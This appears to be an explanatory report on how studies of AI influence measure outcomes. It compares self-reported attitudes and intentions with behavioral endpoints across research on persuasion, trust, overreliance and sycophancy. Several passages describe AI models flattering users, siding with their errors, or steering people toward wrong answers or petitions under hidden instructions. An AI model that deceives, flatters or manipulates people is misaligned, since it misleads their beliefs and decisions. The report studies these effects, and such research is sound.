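# Self-report and behavior as outcomes in studies of how AI influences people

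## What do studies of AI influence measure?

Research on AI influence examines how AI systems change what people believe, feel, decide and do. Most of it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. Psychologists, communication scholars, political scientists and computer scientists contribute, as do AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

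Studies of AI influence fall into four areas. Research on persuasion examines whether an AI can change people's minds or get them to act. The fear is that whoever controls such a system could sway voters or customers on a very large scale. Research on overreliance examines people who follow AI advice when it is wrong, which could cause errors in decisions about health, money or law. Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in an AI matches its reliability. When the match is poor, people may accept bad advice from a weak system or ignore good advice from a strong one. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant, and critics worry that it confirms people in mistaken or hurtful conduct.

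Researchers can rarely observe the harms of AI influence directly, so they judge whether an influence had an effect by measuring an outcome they can observe, called the endpoint. Many endpoints are self-reports, which are people's answers about their own attitudes, feelings, intentions or past actions. Behavioral endpoints are records of acts, such as signing, paying, switching an answer or returning to a product. Two teams can both report that AI "influences people" when one collected ratings and the other collected signatures.

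### How an experiment isolates an effect

Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments, which assign people to treatments by chance. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is evidence that the conversation caused it.

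Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the chatbot's advice. That figure alone doesn't measure the AI's influence, because 59.5 percent of the control group also reported following advice. The treatment effect, the average difference between the groups, is 16.1 percentage points, which is a 27 percent increase over the control group's rate. A reader who mistakes the 27 percent for 27 percentage points overstates the effect by about two-thirds.

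The choice of comparison matters as much as the randomization. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared an AI that endorsed users' conduct in a quarrel with one that disapproved of it. The study had no neutral group because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The difference between the two groups could therefore come from the AI's approval, its disapproval, or both.

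Many endpoints use a Likert scale, a row of numbered options that typically runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A one-point change on a seven-point scale isn't equivalent to one on a scale of 0 to 100, so researchers compare results using a standardized effect size, d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with either ChatGPT or another person. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated the advice as more convincing, with d = 0.91. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI advisor gave a higher rating than about 82 percent of those with a human one. That is a large effect by the usual conventions. *Comparing Large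 Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of weight-loss advice, classes a d of 0.15 as small and 0.48 as medium.

A correlation, r, describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. An individual-level correlation compares people. Maier and colleagues found that people who rated their advisor as more sycophantic tended to rate it as less manipulative, with r of about −0.4. A condition-level correlation compares the versions of a treatment that participants receive. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 versions of a persuasive conversation and found that the versions from which participants reported learning most also had the largest effects on their opinions (r = 0.87). A relationship at one level may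 not hold at the other. For example, people who like a cause more may be more likely to sign a petition for it, even if the messages that most increase liking are no better than others at getting people to sign.

### From a rating to a harm

Outcome measures differ in how directly they capture the harm that motivates the research. The least direct is perceived message effectiveness, which is people's rating of how persuasive a message is. Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, asked 614 young Australians to rate 50 advertisements on items such as "This ad was convincing". On that item, the AI-generated advertisements scored 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale than those from health agencies. These ratings don't measure whether anyone vaped less. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted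 Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of replies to vaccine-skeptical posts, four of the eight items on the effectiveness scale are about whether a message is logical, reasonable and the like. A reader can agree that it is without changing their mind.

Other studies measure attitudes and beliefs. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about four policy proposals moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some studies measure intentions, which are closer to action but need not follow from beliefs. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025), 480 smokers received either a ChatGPT text on the dangers of smoking or one on how tobacco grows. The warnings raised the smokers' estimates of their own risk but did not significantly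 raise their intentions to quit. Cheng and colleagues also measured an intention, people's willingness to repair a real conflict, which was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale after a live chat with the sycophantic AI.

Self-reports of past behavior, such as the advice-following that Luettgau and colleagues recorded, describe actions that have supposedly happened, but they still depend on memory and candor. The researchers warn of poor recall and social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

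In a hypothetical choice, the participant's decision has no real consequences. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had people divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one after a chatbot had argued for one of the two. The trust study *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also uses a hypothetical situation, and it measures reliance by self-report. Participants imagine needing advice in a real situation and answer "how likely would you be to follow the advisor's recommendations?"

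Some studies attach real money to participants' choices, so they measure behavior, though only within the study. Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and carried out the winner's decision on how much to give to charity. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, quiz takers earned money for correct answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, steered them toward a wrong answer, they chose it 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when human persuaders did so.

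A real-world act has consequences outside the study. Hackenburg and colleagues sent willing participants to the websites of real British petitions and counted only those who entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. Akbulut and colleagues also list petition signing among their behavioral measures, but they recorded interest in anonymously signing a petition from an organization they had invented, which is closer to an intention as this report uses the term. Because studies use these labels loosely, readers have to check what participants actually did.

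Logged behavior over time would show whether an influence lasts. For example, a chatbot provider's records would show how often users come back, whereas Cheng and colleagues had only people's stated likelihood of returning. Over a much shorter span, Liu and colleagues found that the AI's persuasive advantage shrank across ten successive quiz questions, which a single answer could not have revealed. *Tailored to you* (2026) covers a longer period, using a longitudinal design that repeatedly measures the same people as they interact with personalized language models.

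The last outcome in the range is the harm itself. In the quiz, it was small and easy to count because wrong answers cost people money. For mental health, Luettgau and colleagues used short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and checked how many participants crossed a clinical threshold or clearly worsened. About 6 to 8 percent did in each group, including the one that talked about hobbies. These questionnaires are also self-reports, so how close a measure is to the harm is a separate question from whether it records self-report or behavior. When the feared harm is distress, a person's own account may be the closest measure available, and a log of their clicks may be a poor substitute.

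### One participant, nine records

Suppose a participant named Hannah joins a study much like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues. She gives her opinion of a petition to protect trees, then chats for seven minutes with an AI that has hidden instructions to get her to sign it. Participants randomly assigned to the control group chat about recycling. The table shows what each endpoint would record about Hannah.

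| Endpoint | Record of Hannah |
|---|---|
| Perceived message effectiveness | Rates the AI's case 6 out of 7 for "convincing" |
| Attitude | Support for the petition rises from 5 to 6 out of 7 |
| Intention | Marks 6 out of 7 for "I intend to sign" |
| Self-reported past behavior | Three weeks later, answers that she has "done something" for the cause |
| Hypothetical choice | Would give the charity £30 of an imaginary £100 |
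| Choice with real stakes | Gives 20p of her £2 bonus |
| Real-world act | Opens the petition page, sees the email field and closes it |
| Logged behavior over time | No visit to the charity's website in six months |
| Resulting harm | Nothing that her own record could show |

Hannah counts as influenced by the AI if a researcher measures attitudes but not if the researcher counts signatures, and both results are correct. The last row is empty because the harm people fear from political persuasion is collective. It would appear, if at all, in petition totals and in how a government responds to them.

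A single participant's data also can't show an effect. Hannah's extra point of support might have come from thinking about trees for seven minutes, or from answering the same question twice, and researchers can only check for this using the average change in the control group. The same is true of behavior. In the first of their two studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, or about 13 additional signatures for every 100 people, but researchers can't tell from the data which 13 people those were. If Hannah had started at 7, the top of the attitude scale, her score could not have risen, even if the conversation had then led her to sign.

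### Why researchers ask instead of observing

Studies often measure self-reports rather than behavior, largely because self-reports cost less and are faster to collect. The 614 young people in the study by Leung and colleagues produced 30,700 sets of ratings, and the median participant finished in 21 minutes. Finding out which of the 50 advertisements reduces vaping would take a separate group for each one and months of follow-up. Studies of rare behaviors also need far larger samples. By the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a difference of d = 0.3 on a rating scale takes about 175 people per group. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent in the share of smokers who quit takes about 3,800 per group, and the researchers must then follow up with those people.

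Ethics also limits what studies can measure. No ethics board would let a researcher create the cases that cause the most alarm, in which a vulnerable person talks to a chatbot for months. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they use small losses that participants believe are real. They also separate outcome harm, the damage that follows when manipulation succeeds, from process harm, the wrong of bypassing a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. They can study process harm without hurting anyone by counting manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, in the AI's messages, although the count did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful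 advice before anyone could read it.

Some things can be learned only by asking people. A bank transfer shows that a person gave money, but not why. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the endpoint was real money, but participants also rated their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven possible reasons for giving, from stirred emotions to anticipated regret. Trust and the conviction of being in the right are states of mind, so behavior offers only indirect evidence of them.

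The preference for self-report also stems from how researchers define persuasion. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, note that social psychologists typically define it as short-term attitude change, which can be measured with a questionnaire before and after the conversation. Communication scholars also include changes in behavior and beliefs that last. Liu and colleagues favor the broader definition because stated attitudes and intentions may miss what drives people to act. The second questionnaire is enough for a researcher who cares only about opinions, but for one who cares about votes or donations, the answers are a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Their usefulness then depends on how well they predict what people go on to do.

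## How often do these studies measure behavior?

Reviewers have counted behavioral outcomes only within particular areas of research on how AI influences people, and their results range from one behavioral outcome in twelve to roughly half of all papers. This range is partly due to real differences between the areas and partly due to the rules reviewers used to select and classify studies.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the most detailed count for persuasion. It statistically pools the results of many experiments that compared language models with human persuaders. An earlier meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), made the same comparison for a wider range of AI systems.

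Three reviews cover trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examines attempts to improve trust calibration. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) deals with the uncanny valley, the unease that people may feel at robots and avatars that look almost but not quite human. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares measures of appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

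Reviews of sycophancy classify model behavior rather than effects on users, so the last row of the table is this report's own count. The discussion of sycophancy below breaks the count down by paper.

| Area | Source | Search date | Unit counted | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI versus human persuasion, language models only | Hölbling and colleagues | 22 May 2025 | 12 effect sizes from 7 studies | One outcome per experiment, whichever comes closest to a real change in belief or behavior | 1 behavior, 1 intention, 10 attitude (2 of them perceived message effectiveness) |
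| AI versus human persuasion, many types of AI | Huang and Wang | Published August 2023 | 121 experiments | Four types of outcome: perceptions, attitudes, intentions, behaviors | The abstract gives a result for each type but no number of experiments |
| Appropriate trust | Mehrotra and colleagues | 15 June 2022 | 65 papers | Questionnaires and interviews measure perceived trust; acts such as relying on the system measure demonstrated trust | About 40% self-report, 26% behavior, 20% both, 14% no user study |
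| Uncanny valley and trust | Alipour and colleagues | 15 October 2024 | 53 studies | A measure is objective if researchers infer trust from decisions, actions or other behavioral outcomes | 46 self-report only, 7 with an objective measure |
| Appropriate reliance | Raees and Papangelis | Mid-2025 and December 2025 | 22 papers | Only papers with an objective metric qualify | 22 of 22, by design |
| Effects of sycophancy on users | This report's own tally | No systematic search | 6 papers | Main effect on users | 4 self-report, 2 behavior |

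### Persuasion

The only behavioral outcome in the count by Hölbling and colleagues comes from the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier. The meta-analysis lists that experiment under the title *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025). The outcome is the compliance rate, meaning how often participants chose the answer their partner argued for. The only intention outcome comes from an experiment with health stories written by GPT-4. The ten attitude outcomes include changes of opinion after political conversations, support for policies and agreement with propaganda claims. Two of the ten are ratings of how effective pro-vaccination messages seemed, so only eight measure people's own views on an issue.

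Hölbling and colleagues' rule for choosing outcomes favors behavior. If an experiment had collected both message ratings and a record of compliance, they would have used the compliance record. Behavior would probably make up a smaller share if every outcome in the seven studies were counted.

Behavior's share also depends on whether we count effect sizes, studies or participants. In the meta-analysis, 1 of 12 effect sizes (8 percent) is for a behavioral outcome, and 1 of 7 studies (14 percent) measured behavior. The experiment that measured behavior, the quiz, had 708 of the 17,422 participants (4 percent).

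Seven studies can't represent all research on AI persuasion. Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for titles containing "persuasion", "persuasive" or a related word and found 112 distinct records. They read 49 in full and rejected 42, 38 of them for methodological reasons such as the lack of a valid comparison between AI and human messages. An experiment that compares an AI persuader only with a control group doesn't qualify, even if it records thousands of signatures. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, had 8 studies and 20,184 participants but the same number of effect sizes, 12.

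The main finding is that AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly overall. The pooled effect was g = 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. This is largely a finding about attitudes, because 11 of the 12 effect sizes are self-reports. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the conversation format and the topic made a difference. They couldn't usefully test whether the result differs for behavior, because only one effect size is behavioral.

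The type of outcome did matter in the larger meta-analysis. Across 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants, Huang and Wang found AI less effective than humans at changing intentions, but found no significant difference for perceptions, attitudes or actual behavior. They don't state in their abstract how many of the experiments measured behavior. Finding no significant difference across sixty experiments would suggest that AI and humans change behavior about equally well, but the same result from five small experiments would mean very little.

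A summary from City University of Hong Kong adds that AI influenced behavior more than humans did when communication was one-way, but not when people could respond. It doesn't give the number of experiments either. The meta-analysis covers systems such as robot journalists, smart speakers and AI doctors. It appeared in August 2023, too early to include much research on today's chatbots.

Wardle and colleagues say that most studies of persuasion by language models measure short-term attitude change. The count by Hölbling and colleagues is consistent with this, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Wardle and colleagues cite it when they describe the dominant approach.

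*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* reviews 30 automated methods that test a model's persuasiveness without human participants. Including such work in the total would further lower the share of studies that measure behavior.

### Trust

Researchers who study appropriate trust record behavior much more often. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 26 percent used only behavioral measures and about 20 percent combined them with self-reports, so nearly half recorded behavior. Another 14 percent presented frameworks or theoretical models without a relevant user study. Excluding those papers raises the share with behavioral data to about 53 percent. These figures are approximate because the percentages imply about 56 papers with user data, but the review elsewhere describes 46 user studies.

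The research question probably explains much of why studies of trust measure behavior more often than studies of persuasion. To judge whether someone's trust is appropriate, researchers need to know when the system was right, so they often give participants a task with correct answers. The data from that task already include whether each participant took the system's advice, so measuring behavior takes almost no extra work. An experiment on opinions about immigration produces no such record unless the researchers also give participants a chance to sign a petition or donate money.

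Much of the behavior in these trust studies took place in simulations. Among the user studies, 45.7 percent simulated risk with points that participants could gain or lose, and 21.7 percent paid bonuses for good performance. Only one used a task that was itself dangerous, dismantling vehicle batteries for recycling. Mehrotra and colleagues find it hard to argue that participants demonstrated trust when nothing was at stake, because participants can then follow the system's advice without believing it deserves their trust.

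The search took place in June 2022, about five months before the release of ChatGPT. Many of the studies involve automated driving or military tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how researchers now study conversations with chatbots.

The review of the uncanny valley has a later search date, but a much smaller share of its studies measured behavior. Only 7 of the 53 studies (13 percent) had an objective measure, and all seven also used questionnaires. In 42 of the 53, participants never interacted with the robot or avatar, but judged it from images, videos or transcripts. Someone who only sees a photograph of a robot can't accept or reject its advice, so researchers can collect little besides ratings. Chatbots are rare here too, appearing in only 2 of the 53 studies.

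Even the seven objective measures mostly differ from ordinary reliance. Three studies used trust games, including one by Mathur and Reichling in which participants saw a robot's face and decided how much virtual money, up to $100, to entrust to it. Others used an investment task or asked participants to choose between humans and robots for help selecting a gift. In five of the seven, participants responded to hypothetical scenarios or static representations. The other two involved a live collaborative game but assessed the agent's competence rather than trust. Alipour and colleagues therefore conclude that no study in their review directly measured trust through behavior in a real interaction.

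We can't estimate how common objective metrics of appropriate reliance are from Raees and Papangelis's review, because they selected their 22 papers for having such metrics. Dividing the 22 papers by the 729 initial search results wouldn't help, because they excluded many papers for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of peer review or of human participants.

They also excluded studies that recorded behavior only as how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer, because those data couldn't show whether the reliance was appropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues include agreement and switching among their behavioral measures, so a study could count as behavioral in their review but not qualify for the other. Of the 22 selected papers, 20 used subjective metrics as well as behavioral ones.

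Older reviews are useful mainly as history. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed research on trust in automated systems up to 2022, and Mehrotra and colleagues took their division into perceived trust, demonstrated trust and mixed approaches from that review. Lai and colleagues covered human–AI decision-making up to 2021, and Eckhardt and colleagues covered reliance on AI up to 2023. According to Raees and Papangelis, the last two had already separated reliance from trust and criticized measuring reliance with subjective metrics.

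### Sycophancy

Reviews of sycophancy are plentiful, but they don't count how often studies measure people's behavior. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers published from 2023 to 2026. It sorts them by whether the AI defers to the user's opinions or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. The largest group, 44 papers, covers models that contradict a correct answer to side with a user's error. *A Scoping Review of Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Littlejohn and Garrard, 2026) examines how 26 papers define sycophancy and induce it in models. "Behavior" in this literature usually means the model's behavior, so a keyword search for the term would badly overstate how often researchers observe people.

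Ye and colleagues note that most empirical studies of sycophancy don't directly measure its effects on what users believe. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues went further in their December 2025 review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, writing that current research "does not evaluate human perception". That is an overstatement, because Cheng and colleagues had already released a preprint in October with two experiments on users. But it fairly describes the many benchmark studies in which researchers test a model's answers without involving users.

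The tally for this report starts with two papers that cite evidence of sycophancy's effects on people, one by Ye and colleagues and the other titled *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Together they cite five works that report changes in users' views, feelings, choices or performance: Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026); Rathje and colleagues (2025); Bo and colleagues (2025); and Li and colleagues (2026). A sixth work, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), contains two user studies. The table classifies each work by its main reported effect on users, based on its own text or the citing papers' descriptions.

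| Work | Main effect on users | Type of endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to take responsibility and repair a relationship | Self-report (intention) |
| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity of attitudes; overconfidence | Self-report (attitude) |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | How effortful and satisfying contact with people feels | Self-report (feelings) |
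| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Ratings of the AI; changes in opinion and confidence | Self-report (ratings and attitude) |
| Bo and colleagues | Task performance and learning | Behavior (performance) |
| Li and colleagues | Choices in AI-assisted decisions | Behavior (choice) |

Four of the six main effects were measured by self-report. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also logged the number of exchanges between user and AI, so three of the six papers include at least one behavioral measure. Self-report's share would be larger if we counted experiments instead of papers, because Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues contribute eight experiments between them.

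The sample is small and depends on which works other researchers chose to cite, but it matches the outcomes that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) lists from earlier user experiments: more extreme attitudes, greater certainty, higher opinions of oneself and more willingness to use the AI again. All are self-reported. None of the main effects in the table concerns whether people actually apologized to someone or returned to a chatbot, although damaged relationships and dependence are central worries about sycophancy.

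### Borderline cases

Coders can differ on whether a quiz answer, a vote intention or a hypothetical donation counts as behavior. The case is strongest for the quiz answer. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, wrong answers cost participants money, so each choice had a real consequence. But a quiz answer is also a statement of what someone believes, and the payment may only encourage people to answer sincerely. A coder who treated quiz answers as statements of belief would count none of the 12 effect sizes in the persuasion meta-analysis as behavior.

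A vote intention is a self-report rather than behavior, since the person may change their mind or stay home on election day. Mehrotra and colleagues also distinguish intentions from actions in their framework, which builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. In the framework, beliefs are a person's picture of the world, intentions are what the person has decided to do, and actions are events that actually occur.

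Counting intentions as behavior would change the totals substantially. The persuasion count would rise from 1 to 2 of 12. The count in the uncanny valley review would rise from 7 to at least 18 of 53, because 18 studies assessed trust through intentions, such as willingness to interact with an agent or follow its recommendations.

The hypothetical donation is the easiest to misclassify because it produces an exact sum of money and looks like a decision. Under Alipour and colleagues' rule, a trust game with virtual money counts as an objective measure. In this report, giving away imaginary money is a hypothetical choice and doesn't count as behavior. Removing the five studies with hypothetical scenarios or static representations leaves 2 of 53 that measure behavior. The behavioral share of the same set of studies can be 4 percent, 13 percent or at least 34 percent, depending on the definition.

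Authors' wording can also mislead anyone counting the studies that measure behavior. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated willingness to apologize, put things right or change their own conduct. But they wrote that talking to an AI about a dispute affects users' "subsequent actions", and they described their experiments as a test of users' "beliefs and decisions". Other passages, and the title, correctly refer to intentions. The version published in *Science* is more careful, with "behavioral inclinations" in the summary and "willingness" in the abstract.

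Other papers that cite Cheng and colleagues tend to omit this qualification. Ye and colleagues, including Cheng, cite the work as evidence that sycophantic interactions alter "prosocial behavior". *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites it, among other papers, for the claim that sycophantic AI changes how people "think and behave". A reviewer who relied on these descriptions would count the work as behavioral, which would raise the number of behavioral papers from two of the six to three.

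## How closely do people's actions follow their attitudes and intentions?

Most studies of AI influence collect self-reports, which would matter little if people reliably acted on what they said. Psychologists and sociologists have argued since the 1930s about how closely actions follow attitudes. The correlation between an attitude and a later act is usually positive and moderate, but it varies widely. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) cites average correlations ranging from −0.20 in one study to 0.73 in another.

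### Early doubts

The sociologist Richard LaPiere published the first famous evidence of an attitude–behavior gap in 1934. He had toured the United States with a Chinese couple at a time when prejudice against Asian people was common. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, only one refused to serve them. Six months later, he wrote to ask each business whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92 percent) said no.

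As a comparison of attitudes with actions, the study has serious flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, so LaPiere couldn't match anyone's answer to their own conduct. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, but the staff had met a particular couple traveling with a white American. Nearly half the businesses never replied. A statement about whom a hotel will admit is also closer to an intention than to a feeling about Chinese people. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) add in *Attitudes versus actions* that later readers have often misunderstood the study. They say that LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and that the mismatch showed that a questionnaire can fail to measure that tendency.

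In a 1969 review of the research, the psychologist Allan Wicker made a broader case that people's actions follow their attitudes only weakly. Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues (2018) describe some of the evidence in *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation*. Across fifteen studies, employees' attitudes toward their work correlated at only 0.14 with their employers' ratings of their performance. Differences in attitude therefore account for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings (0.14 squared). In a study of factory workers, roughly 80 percent attended no union meetings, although 91 percent of those absentees viewed the union favorably.

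Wicker concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, 2017). Five years earlier, the psychologist Leon Festinger (1964) had pointed out that even if people with different attitudes behave differently, changing someone's attitude may not change their behavior, and that very few researchers had checked whether it does. Whether it does is the most important question for research on persuasion, but researchers took decades to collect enough experiments to answer it.

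### Matching the question to the act

A finding from the union study may help explain why the correlations were so low. Only 37 percent of the workers who stayed away from union meetings thought that working conditions had improved since the union arrived, compared with 69 percent of those who attended. A worker could like the union and still see no point in going to its meetings. The researchers had measured attitudes toward the union itself, then compared them with attendance at an evening meeting, which workers might view differently.

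Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen based their reply to Wicker on this point. In a 1977 review, they described every act as having four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. Under their matching principle, an attitude predicts an act well only if the question used to measure the attitude matches the act on these elements.

In a well-known survey of married women about contraception, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) found that attitudes predicted behavior better when the questions were more specific. Attitudes toward birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether the women used birth control pills over the following two years. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes toward the pill, 0.53 for attitudes toward using it, and 0.57 for attitudes toward using it in the next two years. The explained variance therefore rose from less than 1 percent to about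 a third for the same women and the same behavior. The women reported their pill use themselves.

General attitudes predict general patterns of behavior. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen found that attitudes toward religion predicted most single religious acts poorly, but were much better at predicting a combined score for 100 such acts. A person who loves trees may not sign a particular petition to protect them, but over several years may plant some, donate to a charity and complain to the council about felling.

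The principle is easy to apply to a survey. Suppose that researchers want to predict whether people like Hannah, the imaginary participant from the first section, will sign a petition to protect trees. They could ask a general question or a specific one:

| | General item | Specific item | Recorded act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I support protecting trees." | "Before I finish this study, I will sign this petition on the charity's website, giving my name and email address." | Signs the petition |
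| Action | Unspecified | Signing | Signing |
| Target | Trees in general | This petition | This petition |
| Context | Unspecified | The charity's website, with name and email | The charity's website, with name and email |
| Time | Unspecified | Before the study ends | Before the study ends |

Hannah could sincerely agree strongly with the first item and disagree with the second. The second should better predict what she does, because answering it makes her think about the email field before she reaches it. It is less useful for learning what she thinks of trees, since a person who disagrees might just dislike mailing lists.

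Many experiments on persuasion use items that fall between these two. In *The persuasive impact of attitudinal, behavioral, and combined message statements* (2026), by Zhou and Albarracín, participants read social media posts about products such as a mug or a house and rated the statement "I intend to buy the product described in the statement." The item specifies an action and a target, but no time or place, and the participants were not offered anything to buy. Zhou and Albarracín cite correlations of 0.49 to 0.62 between people's attitudes toward a behavior and their intentions and behavior. Those correlations are a reason to measure attitudes toward buying a product instead of toward the product itself, but they don't show how many of these participants would have bought the products.

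Statistical reviews support the matching principle, though less strongly than the contraception survey. Schulze and Wittmann (2003) reanalyzed 27 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* and found that better matching had consistent but fairly small effects. Hagger and Hamilton (2025) noted in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* that earlier meta-analyses of health behavior had not tested the principle, and they are now testing it for physical activity.

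### How strong is the link on average?

*Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies that measured attitudes first and behavior later. The average correlation was 0.38, meaning that attitudes accounted for about 14 percent of the variance in behavior. This is a much stronger relationship than Wicker's pessimistic view implied, but still far too weak to infer a person's actions from their answers. Correlations were higher when the attitude and behavior measures were equally specific. They were also higher when people reported their own behavior, perhaps because the same wish to appear consistent or virtuous affects both answers.

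Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis included only studies in which researchers observed the behavior and people formed the attitudes during the study, such as opinions of unfamiliar puzzles, new products or a proposed university exam. The focus on newly formed attitudes makes the meta-analysis especially relevant to AI persuasion experiments that introduce people to a new issue. Across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, the average correlation between attitudes and behavior was 0.52, which means attitudes accounted for about 27 percent of the variance in behavior.

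The higher figure doesn't show that new attitudes generally predict behavior better than old ones, because many of these participants could act within half an hour of stating their attitude, often in the same laboratory and with no obstacles. In some studies they voted for or against the proposed exam in a laboratory poll, which is barely different from answering another question.

In their 1976 review, *Attitudes and behavior*, Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson similarly found most correlations large enough to suggest that attitudes matter, but too small for attitudes to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures". All of these averages are correlations across individuals, so they don't show whether the messages that change attitudes most also change behavior most.

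### The theory of planned behavior

Fishbein and Ajzen also proposed an explanation of how attitudes lead to action. Their theory of reasoned action, which Ajzen extended in 1985 into the theory of planned behavior, places intention between the two. The theory starts with a person's beliefs about what an act will lead to. Each belief has a strength, b, which is how likely the person thinks the consequence is, and an evaluation, e, which is how good or bad it would be. The attitude toward the act is proportional to the sum of the products:

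attitude ∝ b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Suppose Hannah gives a petition a 30 percent chance of saving the trees, which she values at +3, and a 90 percent chance of bringing her unwanted email, which she values at −1. Her attitude toward signing is 0.3 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so she is indifferent. If a chatbot persuades her that the chance of success is 60 percent, the sum rises to 0.9 and she leans toward signing. The chatbot could get the same result by convincing her that she would receive almost no email, without changing how much she values the trees.

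The next component is the subjective norm, the person's sense of whether people who matter to them think they should act. It is a similar sum, in which each person's supposed opinion counts in proportion to how much the participant wants to comply with it. Perceived behavioral control is the person's belief that they are able to perform the act. Intention is then a weighted sum of the three:

intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

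Researchers estimate the weights from data, and the weights differ between behaviors and populations. Intention leads to behavior if the person actually has control over it. Perceived control can therefore influence behavior in two ways, by encouraging people to form an intention and by indicating whether they will be able to carry it out. Across 39 tests covering ten health behaviors, Hagger and Hamilton found that intentions predicted behavior better among people who felt more in control, which supports the second idea. However, Schulze and Wittmann found that perceived control contributed little to predicting intentions in their sample of studies.

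In a 2001 meta-analysis of 185 studies, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found that the theory of planned behavior accounted for 39 percent of the variance in intentions and 27 percent of the variance in behavior. It accounted for 31 percent of the variance in behavior when people reported their own behavior, but 21 percent when researchers observed it or used objective records. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behavior across 422 studies, which means that intention alone explained 28 percent of the variance. The earlier meta-analyses that Schulze and Wittmann list give correlations from 0.41 to 0.62, or about 17 to 38 percent of the variance. These relationships are strong by the standards of psychology, but they leave most of the differences in what people do unexplained.

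### Does changing an intention change behavior?

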